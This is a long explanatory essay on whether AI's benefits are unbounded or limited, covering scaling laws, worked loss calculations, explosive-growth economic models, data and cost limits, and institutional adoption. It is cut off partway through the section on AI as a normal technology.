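# Are the benefits of AI unbounded, or limited by data, compute and diminishing returns?

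## What scaling is, and what "unbounded" could mean

In artificial intelligence (AI), scaling means improving a model by making it larger and training it on more text with more computing power. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have built their language models this way for years. According to the essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), the entire industry is built on the expectation that bigger models with more training get better. How far scaling can go is partly a technical question, but it also matters for public policy, because people who oppose restrictions on AI often base their arguments on it.

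They argue that AI keeps getting better, that better AI does more good, and that a government that slows AI down therefore deprives humanity of medicines, discoveries and income. This argument combines a claim about technology (capability will keep rising as developers put in more resources), a claim about society (benefits rise along with capability) and a claim about policy (restriction forfeits those benefits). A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. Models might keep improving while hospitals and courts take decades to make use of them. Or the benefits might be enormous, but a restriction might sacrifice little of them because it delayed them by only a year or applied to only a few systems.

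People who doubt that AI's benefits are unbounded usually argue that data, computing power, money or the pace of human institutions will set a limit. Much of the dispute depends on the difference between returns that shrink and returns that stop, which are easy to confuse. Understanding that difference requires some knowledge of how developers train models and what they measure.

### How developers train a language model

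A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is the unit of text the model processes, on average a little shorter than a word. The function contains a very large number of values, called parameters, that training adjusts.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over a very large corpus, compares its predictions with the tokens that followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. After enough repetitions, the model can continue almost any text.

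The standard measure of success is the pretraining loss, which is the average error of the model's predictions on text it has not seen. For a single token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and a probability of one gives zero. Some researchers prefer to quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, which means that on average the model is as unsure as someone guessing among seven equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is therefore the same as the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wants developers to adopt log-perplexity as a common measure for comparing their models and setting shared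 safety standards.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training or running a model takes, and its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation). A rough count is easy to make. To process one token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so

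compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Making a model ten times larger and training it on ten times as much text therefore takes a hundred times the compute.

Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Kaplan also points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning.

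The last term is inference compute, the compute a trained model uses when it answers. Generating each token takes about two operations per parameter. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer uses about eleven times as much compute to generate text as one that gives a 100-token answer immediately. Developers can get better answers this way without training a new model.

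### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size, training data or compute. To find one, researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, record the final losses and fit a curve to the results. The curve may not hold outside the range of those measurements.

The first well-known set came from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a team led by the same Jared Kaplan together with Sam McCandlish of OpenAI. They trained models with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Where only the number of parameters held a model back, they found

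L = (K/N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position) and K is a fitted constant, about 88 trillion. Data and compute gave formulas of the same form, with exponents of 0.095 and 0.050.

These are power laws, which means that multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 5 percent, whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion, although the second step adds a thousand times as many parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that diminishing returns in the 2020 laws mean that each doubling of model size or data reduces the loss by only a few percent. The loss falls even more slowly with compute. With an exponent of 0.050, halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or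 about a million times.

The loss cannot fall to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. No reader can be certain, for example, which surname a novelist will choose for the next character. The 2020 formulas, taken literally, allow a loss of zero, but Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends must eventually level off, and they tried to estimate where. They calculated that the most efficient use of compute required training data to grow only slowly, so at some scale the compute formula would give a lower loss than the data formula allowed. They put this crossing point near a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, but stressed that these values were highly uncertain, by an order of magnitude in either direction.

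Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the limit into the formula itself. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The parts are:

- L, the pretraining loss;
- N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens;
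- E, the loss floor, which is the error that even an ideal predictor would make because text is partly unpredictable;
- A/N^a, the extra error that comes from the model's limited size, however well the developer trains it;
- B/D^b, the extra error that comes from stopping after a limited amount of text.

A and B set how large the two extra errors are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

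The teams also disagreed about how to use additional compute. Given ten times as much, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues would have multiplied both by about 3.2. They tested their advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 20 per parameter. This took the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and the 2022 formula is now known by its name.

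*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced much of the difference from the earlier advice to the way the 2020 team counted parameters, combined with the small size of its models. Most large models of the period had followed the 2020 pattern, with ever more parameters trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Developers had therefore misallocated a great deal of compute by relying on a curve that fitted its own data very well. This is a good reason to be cautious about extrapolating any of these curves, whether the conclusion is hopeful or gloomy.

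The 2022 constants have also needed correction. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the reported constants fitted them badly. Part of the error came from rounding. The rest came from a fitting procedure that stopped too early, as one of the 2022 paper's lead authors later confirmed. The new fit has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, and it still implies about 20 tokens per parameter. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for repeated text, because the Chinchilla formula holds only if the model sees every token once. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, reviews both laws, the attempts to reconcile them, and the ways fitting such curves goes wrong.

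### A worked example

Numbers make the formula easier to judge. With Chinchilla's own size and data, the published 2022 constants give

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 before rounding the parts.

The table repeats the calculation for models with ten and a hundred times more of everything.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Error from model size | Error from limited data | Loss | Part above the floor |
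|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | 0.247 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 | 0.124 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 | 0.062 |

The first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.12, and the next one lowers it by only 0.06. A hundredfold increase can sound disappointing if described as cutting the loss by 6 percent, or impressive if described as removing half of all the removable error. Both descriptions are correct. Kaplan and colleagues leaned towards the second, suggesting that the distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure and that even a small decrease in it could represent a significant gain in quality.

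The table deserves some caution, because the formula was fitted to models of up to about 16 billion parameters and the lower rows go far beyond that. The floor is also less certain than it looks. The constants of Besiroglu and colleagues give Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, close to the original 1.94, but only 0.16 of that lies above the floor instead of 0.25, which leaves about a third less room for improvement. They put the floor at 1.817, with a standard error of 0.03. This is slightly higher than the loss of 1.814 that the original constants predict for the 700-billion-parameter model, so under the corrected constants no model could reach that loss.

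A hundred times the compute also does not have to cost a hundred times as much. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) argues that the compute in these formulas is best understood as an abstract amount of work, called logical compute. The practical burden of doing that work depends on efficiency as well as on the exponent. On this account, progress can stay fast even as the formula's returns diminish.

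The formulas also have no term for time. They give the loss for a given model size and amount of data, but not how quickly developers will reach that scale or whether they will find a better training method on the way. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a note for the AI evaluation organisation METR, examined figures that OpenAI had released for 13 of its models. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Loss can fall faster over time in this way even if returns to compute diminish.

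### Shrinking returns and returns that stop

In mathematics, a quantity is unbounded if it eventually passes any given number as its input grows. It is bounded if there is a ceiling it never passes, however large the input. Diminishing returns mean that each additional unit of input adds less than the one before. A quantity with diminishing returns may or may not have a ceiling.

Suppose AI's benefit to society is 10 today, in some invented unit, and depends only on compute. If growth is proportional, ten times the compute brings ten times the benefit. If it is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in compute adds another 10 units. If it approaches a ceiling of, say, 40, each tenfold increase in compute closes half the remaining gap.

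| Compute relative to today | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional growth | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Logarithmic growth | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Growth towards a ceiling of 40 | 10 | 25 | 32.5 | 36.3 | 39.5 |

Only proportional growth is free of diminishing returns. With logarithmic growth, returns diminish severely. The first extra 10 units require an additional nine times today's compute, and the next 10 require an additional ninety times. But logarithmic growth never stops, and it eventually passes any level, whether 40 or 1,000. So evidence of diminishing returns, however strong, cannot by itself establish that AI's benefits are limited.

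A benefit can be mathematically unbounded and still be quite limited in practice. On the logarithmic curve, reaching a benefit of 1,000 would take 10^99 times today's compute, and 10^99 is far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The table also shows that the curve with a ceiling is ahead of the logarithm at 10 and 100 times today's compute, and falls behind only later. A policy that delays AI by a few years gives up the gains from the next stretch of the curve, so the slope in the near future matters much more for judging it than whether a ceiling exists. The ceiling becomes important for judging a permanent halt or claims about the very long run.

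Data from a limited range will rarely show which curve applies. Researchers often plot results on a chart with a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each step is a tenfold increase and logarithmic growth appears as a straight line. But Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* includes results from a mathematics test and a programming test in which the straight stretches turn out to be the middle of an S-shaped curve once the chart covers a wider range. Those scores had to flatten because they can't exceed 100 percent, so the flattening may mean only that the tests had become too easy.

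### Why a floor on loss is not a ceiling on capability

In the Chinchilla formula, no amount of data or compute takes the loss below E. That bound does not imply that AI itself must approach a ceiling.

E measures how unpredictable human writing is. A model that reached it would have learned everything the preceding words reveal about the next token. That standard is very high, since working out a correct mathematical proof, for example, helps a model predict the proof's last line. E doesn't measure how capable such a model would be.

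The loss is also an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with difficult reasoning. If one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a better model raises the probability of getting it right from 10 percent to 90 percent, the average loss falls by about 0.002, or roughly a tenth of one percent for a model like Chinchilla. The change would be almost invisible on a chart of loss, but a user who relied on the model for arguments would find it far better. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss might hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

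When one quantity shrinks towards a limit, another that depends on it can still grow without limit. If a worker makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps, the first mistake comes after 100 steps on average. At 0.1 percent it comes after 1,000, and at 0.01 percent after 10,000. The error rate can never go below zero, but there is no upper limit on the length of job the worker can finish. Something similar might hold for loss. In the worked example, each hundredfold increase in compute halves the part of the loss above the floor. If capability were inversely proportional to that part, it would double each time, so it would grow with diminishing returns but no ceiling. Nobody has shown that capability follows this rule. A floor on loss is equally compatible with capability that keeps growing and capability that flattens out.

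Models can also gain capability after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Both predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but GPT-4o reached 127 on an index of capability and o3 reached 149. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. The index's units are set by convention, so the 22-point difference can't be converted into a percentage. It does show that capability can improve considerably with almost no change in how well a model predicts text, which is the only quantity the formula limits.

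None of this proves that capability is unbounded. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a short essay that compares the 2020 and 2022 curves, notes that it is unclear how loss translates into practical performance. That uncertainty weakens confident forecasts of a plateau as much as forecasts of endless improvement.

Greater capability does not always bring greater benefit, so a floor on loss is an even poorer guide to the limits of benefit than to the limits of capability. Some goods have natural ceilings. Once doctors can cure every case of a disease, a more capable model cannot help them cure more. Other goods, such as scientific knowledge, have no obvious point of completion.

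## The view that AI's benefits are open-ended

The most concrete hopes for AI concern medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He wrote that doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and most cancers, and that people might live to 150.

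Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin only once "powerful AI" exists. By this he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do at a computer. It can also run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei does not expect even this system to transform the world overnight, because experiments and construction take time. But Amodei finds it equally implausible that scarce data and slow institutions would leave such a system with little to add. The useful question, in Amodei's view, is how much a particular task gains from more intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and more intelligence likewise achieves little where something else is scarce. Amodei lists five things that might be:

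- speed in the outside world, since cells, animals and people react at their own pace and many experiments have to follow one another;
- data, which particle physicists lack when they try to choose between their many theories;
- predictability, since even a very powerful AI could see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic system;
- human permission and cooperation, including laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's willingness to change their habits;
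- room within the laws of physics.

Amodei treats only the laws of physics as absolute limits. He expects intelligence to get around most of the others over time, for example by speeding up the construction of a bigger particle accelerator or by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells.

Amodei's forecast of a tenfold acceleration rests on his view that biology is short of talent, which AI could supply in bulk. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and many of the discoveries do not depend on one another. Such discoveries also often come later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, the gene-editing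 technique, but took another 25 years to realise that they could edit genes with it.

The speed of progress is still limited. Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both would require progress at least a hundred times as fast as today's, but a single year leaves too little time for experiments that must wait for the results of earlier ones.

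Amodei argues that clinical trials are a smaller obstacle than they appear, because much of their slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months.

All this is informed guesswork, as Amodei admits. CRISPR shows that one important discovery could have come sooner, but not how many others could be made sooner. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reaches a similar figure without relying on biology. According to this 2025 paper, research effort worldwide is growing by less than 5 percent a year, while the total cognitive work done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once the AI total rivals the human one, research effort would surge enough to produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. That argument also depends on research effort being the main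 limit on progress.

Amodei is less confident about economics than about medicine. He calls growth of 20 percent a year in poor countries a "dream scenario". He thinks perhaps half of the health benefits would reach the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

A person can believe in enormous benefits from AI and also support some restriction. Amodei repeated in September that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, but in the same essay he called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He still rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

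### The argument for explosive growth

World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, asks whether AI could cause "explosive growth", meaning a rate of 30 percent, which would double output every two to three years.

The argument begins with the fact that every factory can use the same invention at once, while a machine can work in only one factory at a time. If a country doubles its workers and machines, it can roughly double its output by building a copy of everything it has. If it also gains better ideas, output more than doubles.

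However, people produce ideas, and the number of people has been hard to raise. For most of history, higher output fed a larger population, which produced more ideas, which raised output again. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses this loop to explain why growth accelerated over the last 10,000 years. The loop broke when richer societies began to have fewer children. Extra income could still buy machines, but it no longer led to more people. If AI could do the work of people, extra income could buy more AI workers, and growth could accelerate again.

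Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, express this in two equations, which in slightly different notation are

Y = T × K^b

growth rate of T = c × R^p / T^q

The parts are:

- Y, the economy's output, and T, its level of technology;
- K, the inputs that investment can increase, which means machines today and would include workers if AI could replace them;
- R, the investment in research, and c, a constant;
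- b and p, which set how quickly returns to production and research diminish;
- q, which sets how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.

Growth accelerates if b + p/q is greater than 1. Erdil and Besiroglu take a value of 0.32 for p/q from research on US productivity. If doubling the machines and AI workers doubles output, then b is 1 and the sum is 1.32. Doubling every input would eventually multiply output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. If the economy reinvested the extra output, the next doubling would come sooner.

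The result does not hold without AI workers. Elsewhere in the paper, Erdil and Besiroglu give labour an exponent of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for machines, and adding 0.32 brings the total to only 0.62. Doubling everything that money can buy would then raise output by only about half, and growth would fade unless the population grew.

So the crucial assumption is that investment can increase the supply of labour. The model includes diminishing returns to research, but growth still accelerates as ideas get harder to find, as long as b stays above 0.68.

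But the assumption is demanding, because AI would have to do nearly everything that people do, including physical work, at a reasonable price. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that the computing equipment and electricity for an AI equivalent of one worker would cost about $15,000, assuming that the software was as efficient as a human brain performing 10^15 operations a second. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its output could grow by 30 percent a year even without new ideas. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. The $15,000 estimate excludes the cost of robots.

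Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, offer an even simpler model for the case in which machines can fully replace people:

output = a × machines + b × people

Here a is the number of machines one machine can build in a year, and b is what one person adds. Even if a never improves, the stock of machines grows exponentially, because machines build more machines. If a rises, growth accelerates. Labour's share of income falls towards zero in either case, so unlimited growth in output would not guarantee unlimited growth in wages.

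Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about AI that automates only research while people do the rest of the work. With average returns to research of about one third and a constant population, automating research alone would not sustain even steady exponential growth. Returns appear to be much higher in computer hardware and software, so Trammell and Korinek do not rule out a growth explosion that begins in those fields.

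In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present a model in which progress in one field helps research in others. In one simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite within six years. Their column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, reports that having AI take over 13 percent of tasks in every sector would also be enough for explosive growth.

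That threshold is so low partly because the calculation assumes there are no bottlenecks, in which slow human tasks hold back everything else. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), in a review of the debate, notes that other economists think bottlenecks would limit the explosion. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but find that fast enough automation could overcome them.

Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine objections, including regulation and scarce resources, and estimate that if AI can do most or all of the work in the economy, the chance of explosive growth this century is about even. They consider an estimate below 20 percent unreasonably low, but also warn against high confidence, because they are applying the models far beyond the conditions that economists have observed.

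### Andreessen, Barnett and the cost of waiting

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a much broader claim, with far fewer conditions, in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He argues that growth can come only from population, natural resources or technology. Since rich countries' populations are shrinking and natural resources are sharply limited, he concludes that only technology can sustain growth. In his account, AI makes workers more productive, which raises wages, then demand, then supply, with "no upper bound". He wants intelligence and energy to reinforce each other and hopes to drive both "to infinity".

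Andreessen concludes in the manifesto that any slowing of AI will cost lives, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder".

Andreessen supports the claim of endless growth by arguing that human wants are endless. But endless wants don't guarantee that anyone will be able to supply what people want, and the manifesto contains no model or estimate showing that supply can keep up.

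Other opponents of restriction claim less. R Street's *Stop the AI Pause*, a 2023 article by Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole, warned that a proposed six-month pause might delay or prevent advances such as earlier cancer detection and cheaper energy. It also acknowledged that many of these advances would take years to reach the public even without a pause. This makes the harm from a short pause harder to estimate, since a treatment held up by trials may arrive less than six months later than it otherwise would, or no later at all.

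Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, bases the case for acceleration on the billions of people alive today, who would gain from faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products. Amodei's father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, illustrates the argument's moral force. For someone in his position, a delay of a few years is a permanent loss, even if medicine is still improving in a thousand years.

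### From very large to unbounded

Of these writers, Andreessen comes closest to saying that AI's benefits have no limit. Amodei treats physical laws as absolute, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that resource limits must eventually stop output from growing. But they believe those limits are far away.

The infinite output in some growth models does not show otherwise. With Erdil and Besiroglu's sum of 1.32, each doubling of output takes about 80 percent as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the second takes 16 and the third about 13, and infinitely many doublings fit into roughly a century. No real economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equations must stop being accurate before then, but they cannot be used to predict when.

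Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that humanity could build on about a hundred times as much land as it does now and use about a thousand times as much energy. Explosive growth would still use up that room quickly. The table shows how long output would take to reach various ceilings.

| Ceiling relative to today's output | Years at 3 percent growth | Years at 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 156 | 18 |
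| 1,000 times | 234 | 26 |
| 10,000 times | 312 | 35 |

If resource use grew in proportion to output, an economy growing by 30 percent a year would run out of land in 18 years and energy in 26. The people who expect the fastest growth therefore have the most reason to consider resource limits.

Output can grow without a proportional increase in resources. A better medicine, for example, may take no more material than a worse one. Trammell and Korinek show that a fixed resource such as land eventually halts growth if nothing can replace it. If machines can partly replace it, and land earns 5 percent of income, growth continues without end but no longer accelerates. In that case, with a constant population and technology improving by 1 percent a year, full automation would raise growth from about 1.5 percent a year to 20 percent. Nobody knows how far such substitution can go, so the claim that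 the benefits are unbounded remains unproven.

Most of the case against restriction does not depend on AI's benefits being open-ended. Barnett's argument would hold even if AI cured several major diseases over the next twenty years and then never improved again. It depends only on the cures coming fairly soon and a restriction delaying them. A limit that AI would reach only in the distant future matters when judging a permanent ban, but it matters little when judging a delay of a few years.

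Unbounded benefits could even weaken the case against a short delay. If the benefits accumulate for millions of years, starting a year late loses a tiny fraction of them, while a catastrophe that ended the process would eliminate nearly all. Barnett avoids this difficulty by giving priority to people alive now, many of whom would die before delayed benefits reached them.

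## The view that technical or social limits will bind

People who doubt that AI's benefits are open-ended hold two positions, which public debate often treats as one. Some expect the technology to stall because developers will run out of good training data or because larger models will cost more than they are worth. Others expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that hospitals, companies and governments will need decades to make full use of it. A new model that is far better than the last one is evidence against the first position but does little to weaken the second.

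### Peak data and the return to research

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and, as its chief scientist, helped establish the strategy of scaling. In December 2024, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, he said that the field had reached "peak data". Compute was still growing, thanks to better chips and larger clusters, but there is only one internet. Sutskever called its text the fossil fuel of AI and concluded that pretraining as the industry knew it would end.

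Under the Chinchilla formula, a fixed supply of text would limit the gains from larger models, because the error from limited data stays the same however large the model becomes. The earlier example, a model with 700 billion parameters trained on 14 trillion tokens, has a predicted loss of 1.81. Making that model infinitely large without adding text would lower the loss only to 1.78.

In the same talk, Sutskever named synthetic data, AI agents and inference compute as possible successors to pretraining, so he was not predicting that AI itself would stop improving. He also showed a chart of brain size against body size, on which human ancestors follow a different line from other mammals. He suggested that AI researchers could find a new way to scale, as happened in human evolution.

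Sutskever developed the point in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He called the years from 2012 to 2020 an age of research and the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said that the age of research was now returning, with much bigger computers. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. His main complaint was that models generalise much worse than people do. They score very well on tests and then make mistakes in ordinary work that nobody would expect from the scores. Sutskever thinks a better method of learning could fix this, so the limit he describes applies to the current way of training models. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company that exists to build AI that surpasses people.

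### Smaller models and rising prices

In her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker, who used to lead the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing rapidly. Scaling laws predict loss fairly well, but they predict performance on real tasks poorly. Hooker also thinks the industry's faith in size has marginalized universities and drawn attention away from more interesting ways to make progress.

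Part of Hooker's evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones from a year or so before. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion. Meta trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion, but by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the training still took only about a fifth as much compute. Running the smaller model also takes about 1/22 as much compute per token. Hooker credits such gains to better data, better training after pretraining and more compute used when answering.

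The comparison shows that better methods can replace a great deal of compute, but not that more compute has stopped helping, since Meta's 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 beat the small one. In the efficiency argument described earlier, Lu draws an optimistic conclusion from similar facts. Hooker's evidence is strong against the idea that size is the only route to better AI, but much weaker against the idea that AI will keep improving.

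Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, has described a point at which the next gain in capability is no longer worth its cost. He did not think the industry had reached that point in July 2024, when he said on a podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital that scaling had not yet reached diminishing returns. He presumably meant that further gains were still worth the money, since the scaling laws show diminishing returns at every size.

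The earlier table of logarithmic growth illustrates Scott's point. Suppose a training run at today's scale costs $1 billion and each unit of benefit is worth $2 billion. A run ten times larger costs $10 billion and adds 10 units, worth $20 billion, so it is worthwhile. A run a hundred times larger costs $100 billion and adds only another 10 units, so a sensible developer stops before it. But if the price of compute falls by 90%, the hundredfold run costs $10 billion and becomes worthwhile. This kind of limit rises whenever chips or training methods improve.

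A developer compares the cost of a training run with its own revenue. If most of a model's value goes to patients or other businesses, the developer may stop scaling even though going further would still benefit the public.

### The AI100 report

In November 2026 an expert panel reported that AI scaling is running into constraints on data and compute. The panel was convened by the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a project based at Stanford University that asks a new panel to assess the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford chaired the 12-member panel, which wrote the project's third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*. According to the summary by Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but finds that these constraints are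 now moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute.

In *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, Constantin (2026) reports the panel's two reasons: good text that developers have not already used is getting scarce, and the compute behind the most advanced models has become too expensive. The panel expects longer reasoning, better algorithms and smaller models to play a larger part.

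Sutskever, Hooker and Scott gave much the same reasons, but the agreement is not entirely independent because Hooker sat on the panel. The expected move to longer reasoning still requires compute, but shifts some of the spending from training a model to running it.

"Running out of road" also overstates the panel's conclusions. The panel calls the pace of the past five years unprecedented and writes that, if it continues, the next five should surprise people just as much. It lists mathematics and software development among the fields that AI is already transforming, though people had thought both were beyond AI's reach. It also warns that its report will be out of date by the time anyone reads it.

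The panel's financial findings may matter more than its technical ones. Constantin reports that investment in chips and data centres has surpassed earlier booms, while AI's economic effects do not yet show up in national statistics or companies' returns. "AI is not yet paying its way," the panel writes. If investors decide that it never will, they could stop funding larger training runs even while those runs still produce better models. Local opposition could also hold back larger runs. In early November, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

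### How earlier predictions of a wall turned out

Several well-known predictions of a technical wall have failed. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots could answer such questions within about a year. In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. GPT-4 came out a year later and did much better on almost every test. In October 2023 Bill Gates said that the technology had probably reached a plateau and that GPT-5 would not be much better than GPT-4. Before GPT-5 appeared, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index mentioned earlier.

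Predictions of when data will run out have also moved later. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, forecast that developers would use up high-quality text by 2026. Two years later, they moved the likely date to between 2026 and 2032.

Narrower claims have proved more accurate. François Chollet, who designed a set of visual puzzles called ARC to test reasoning, argued that making language models larger would not be enough to solve them. GPT-4o scored about 5 percent on the puzzles in 2024. In December of that year, an early version of o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76 percent. Chollet was right that larger models alone would not be enough, but this did not mean that the puzzles would stay out of reach. Marcus's warning that models would remain unreliable has also held up better than his headline, and Sutskever made a similar complaint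 in late 2025.

Sutskever's forecast has a mixed record. Developers did turn to reinforcement learning, synthetic data and longer reasoning, as he expected, but pretraining did not stop producing gains. Lorica notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published measurements in which successive generations of models predict text better, and that these improvements have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. OpenAI's chief scientist thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. That would support Sutskever's view that research is important, but would prove wrong the people who expected a plateau.

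Most of the failed forecasts came from people who treated a weakness in one generation of models as permanent, while the accurate ones were predictions that a particular method would not be enough. This record gives reason to distrust predictions that progress is about to stop, but it does not rule out a later limit, especially one caused by cost.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the best-known version of the institutional argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so calling AI normal does not imply that its effects will be small. They reject both utopian and dystopian accounts that treat AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

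In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also say that people drawn to their thesis by disappointment with GPT-5 may not have understood it. Whether a model is weak or strong is not evidence for or against the thesis.

The argument separates several steps, each with its own speed: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people begin to use the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. A better model speeds up the invention of methods, but the later steps depend on training, law, trust and habit. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the spread of AI lags decades behind its invention in uses where mistakes can kill.

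The switch from steam to electricity in factories is a precedent. Owners at first put electric motors where the steam engine had been, and gained little. The large gains came after they had redesigned whole buildings around the production line, which took about 40 years.

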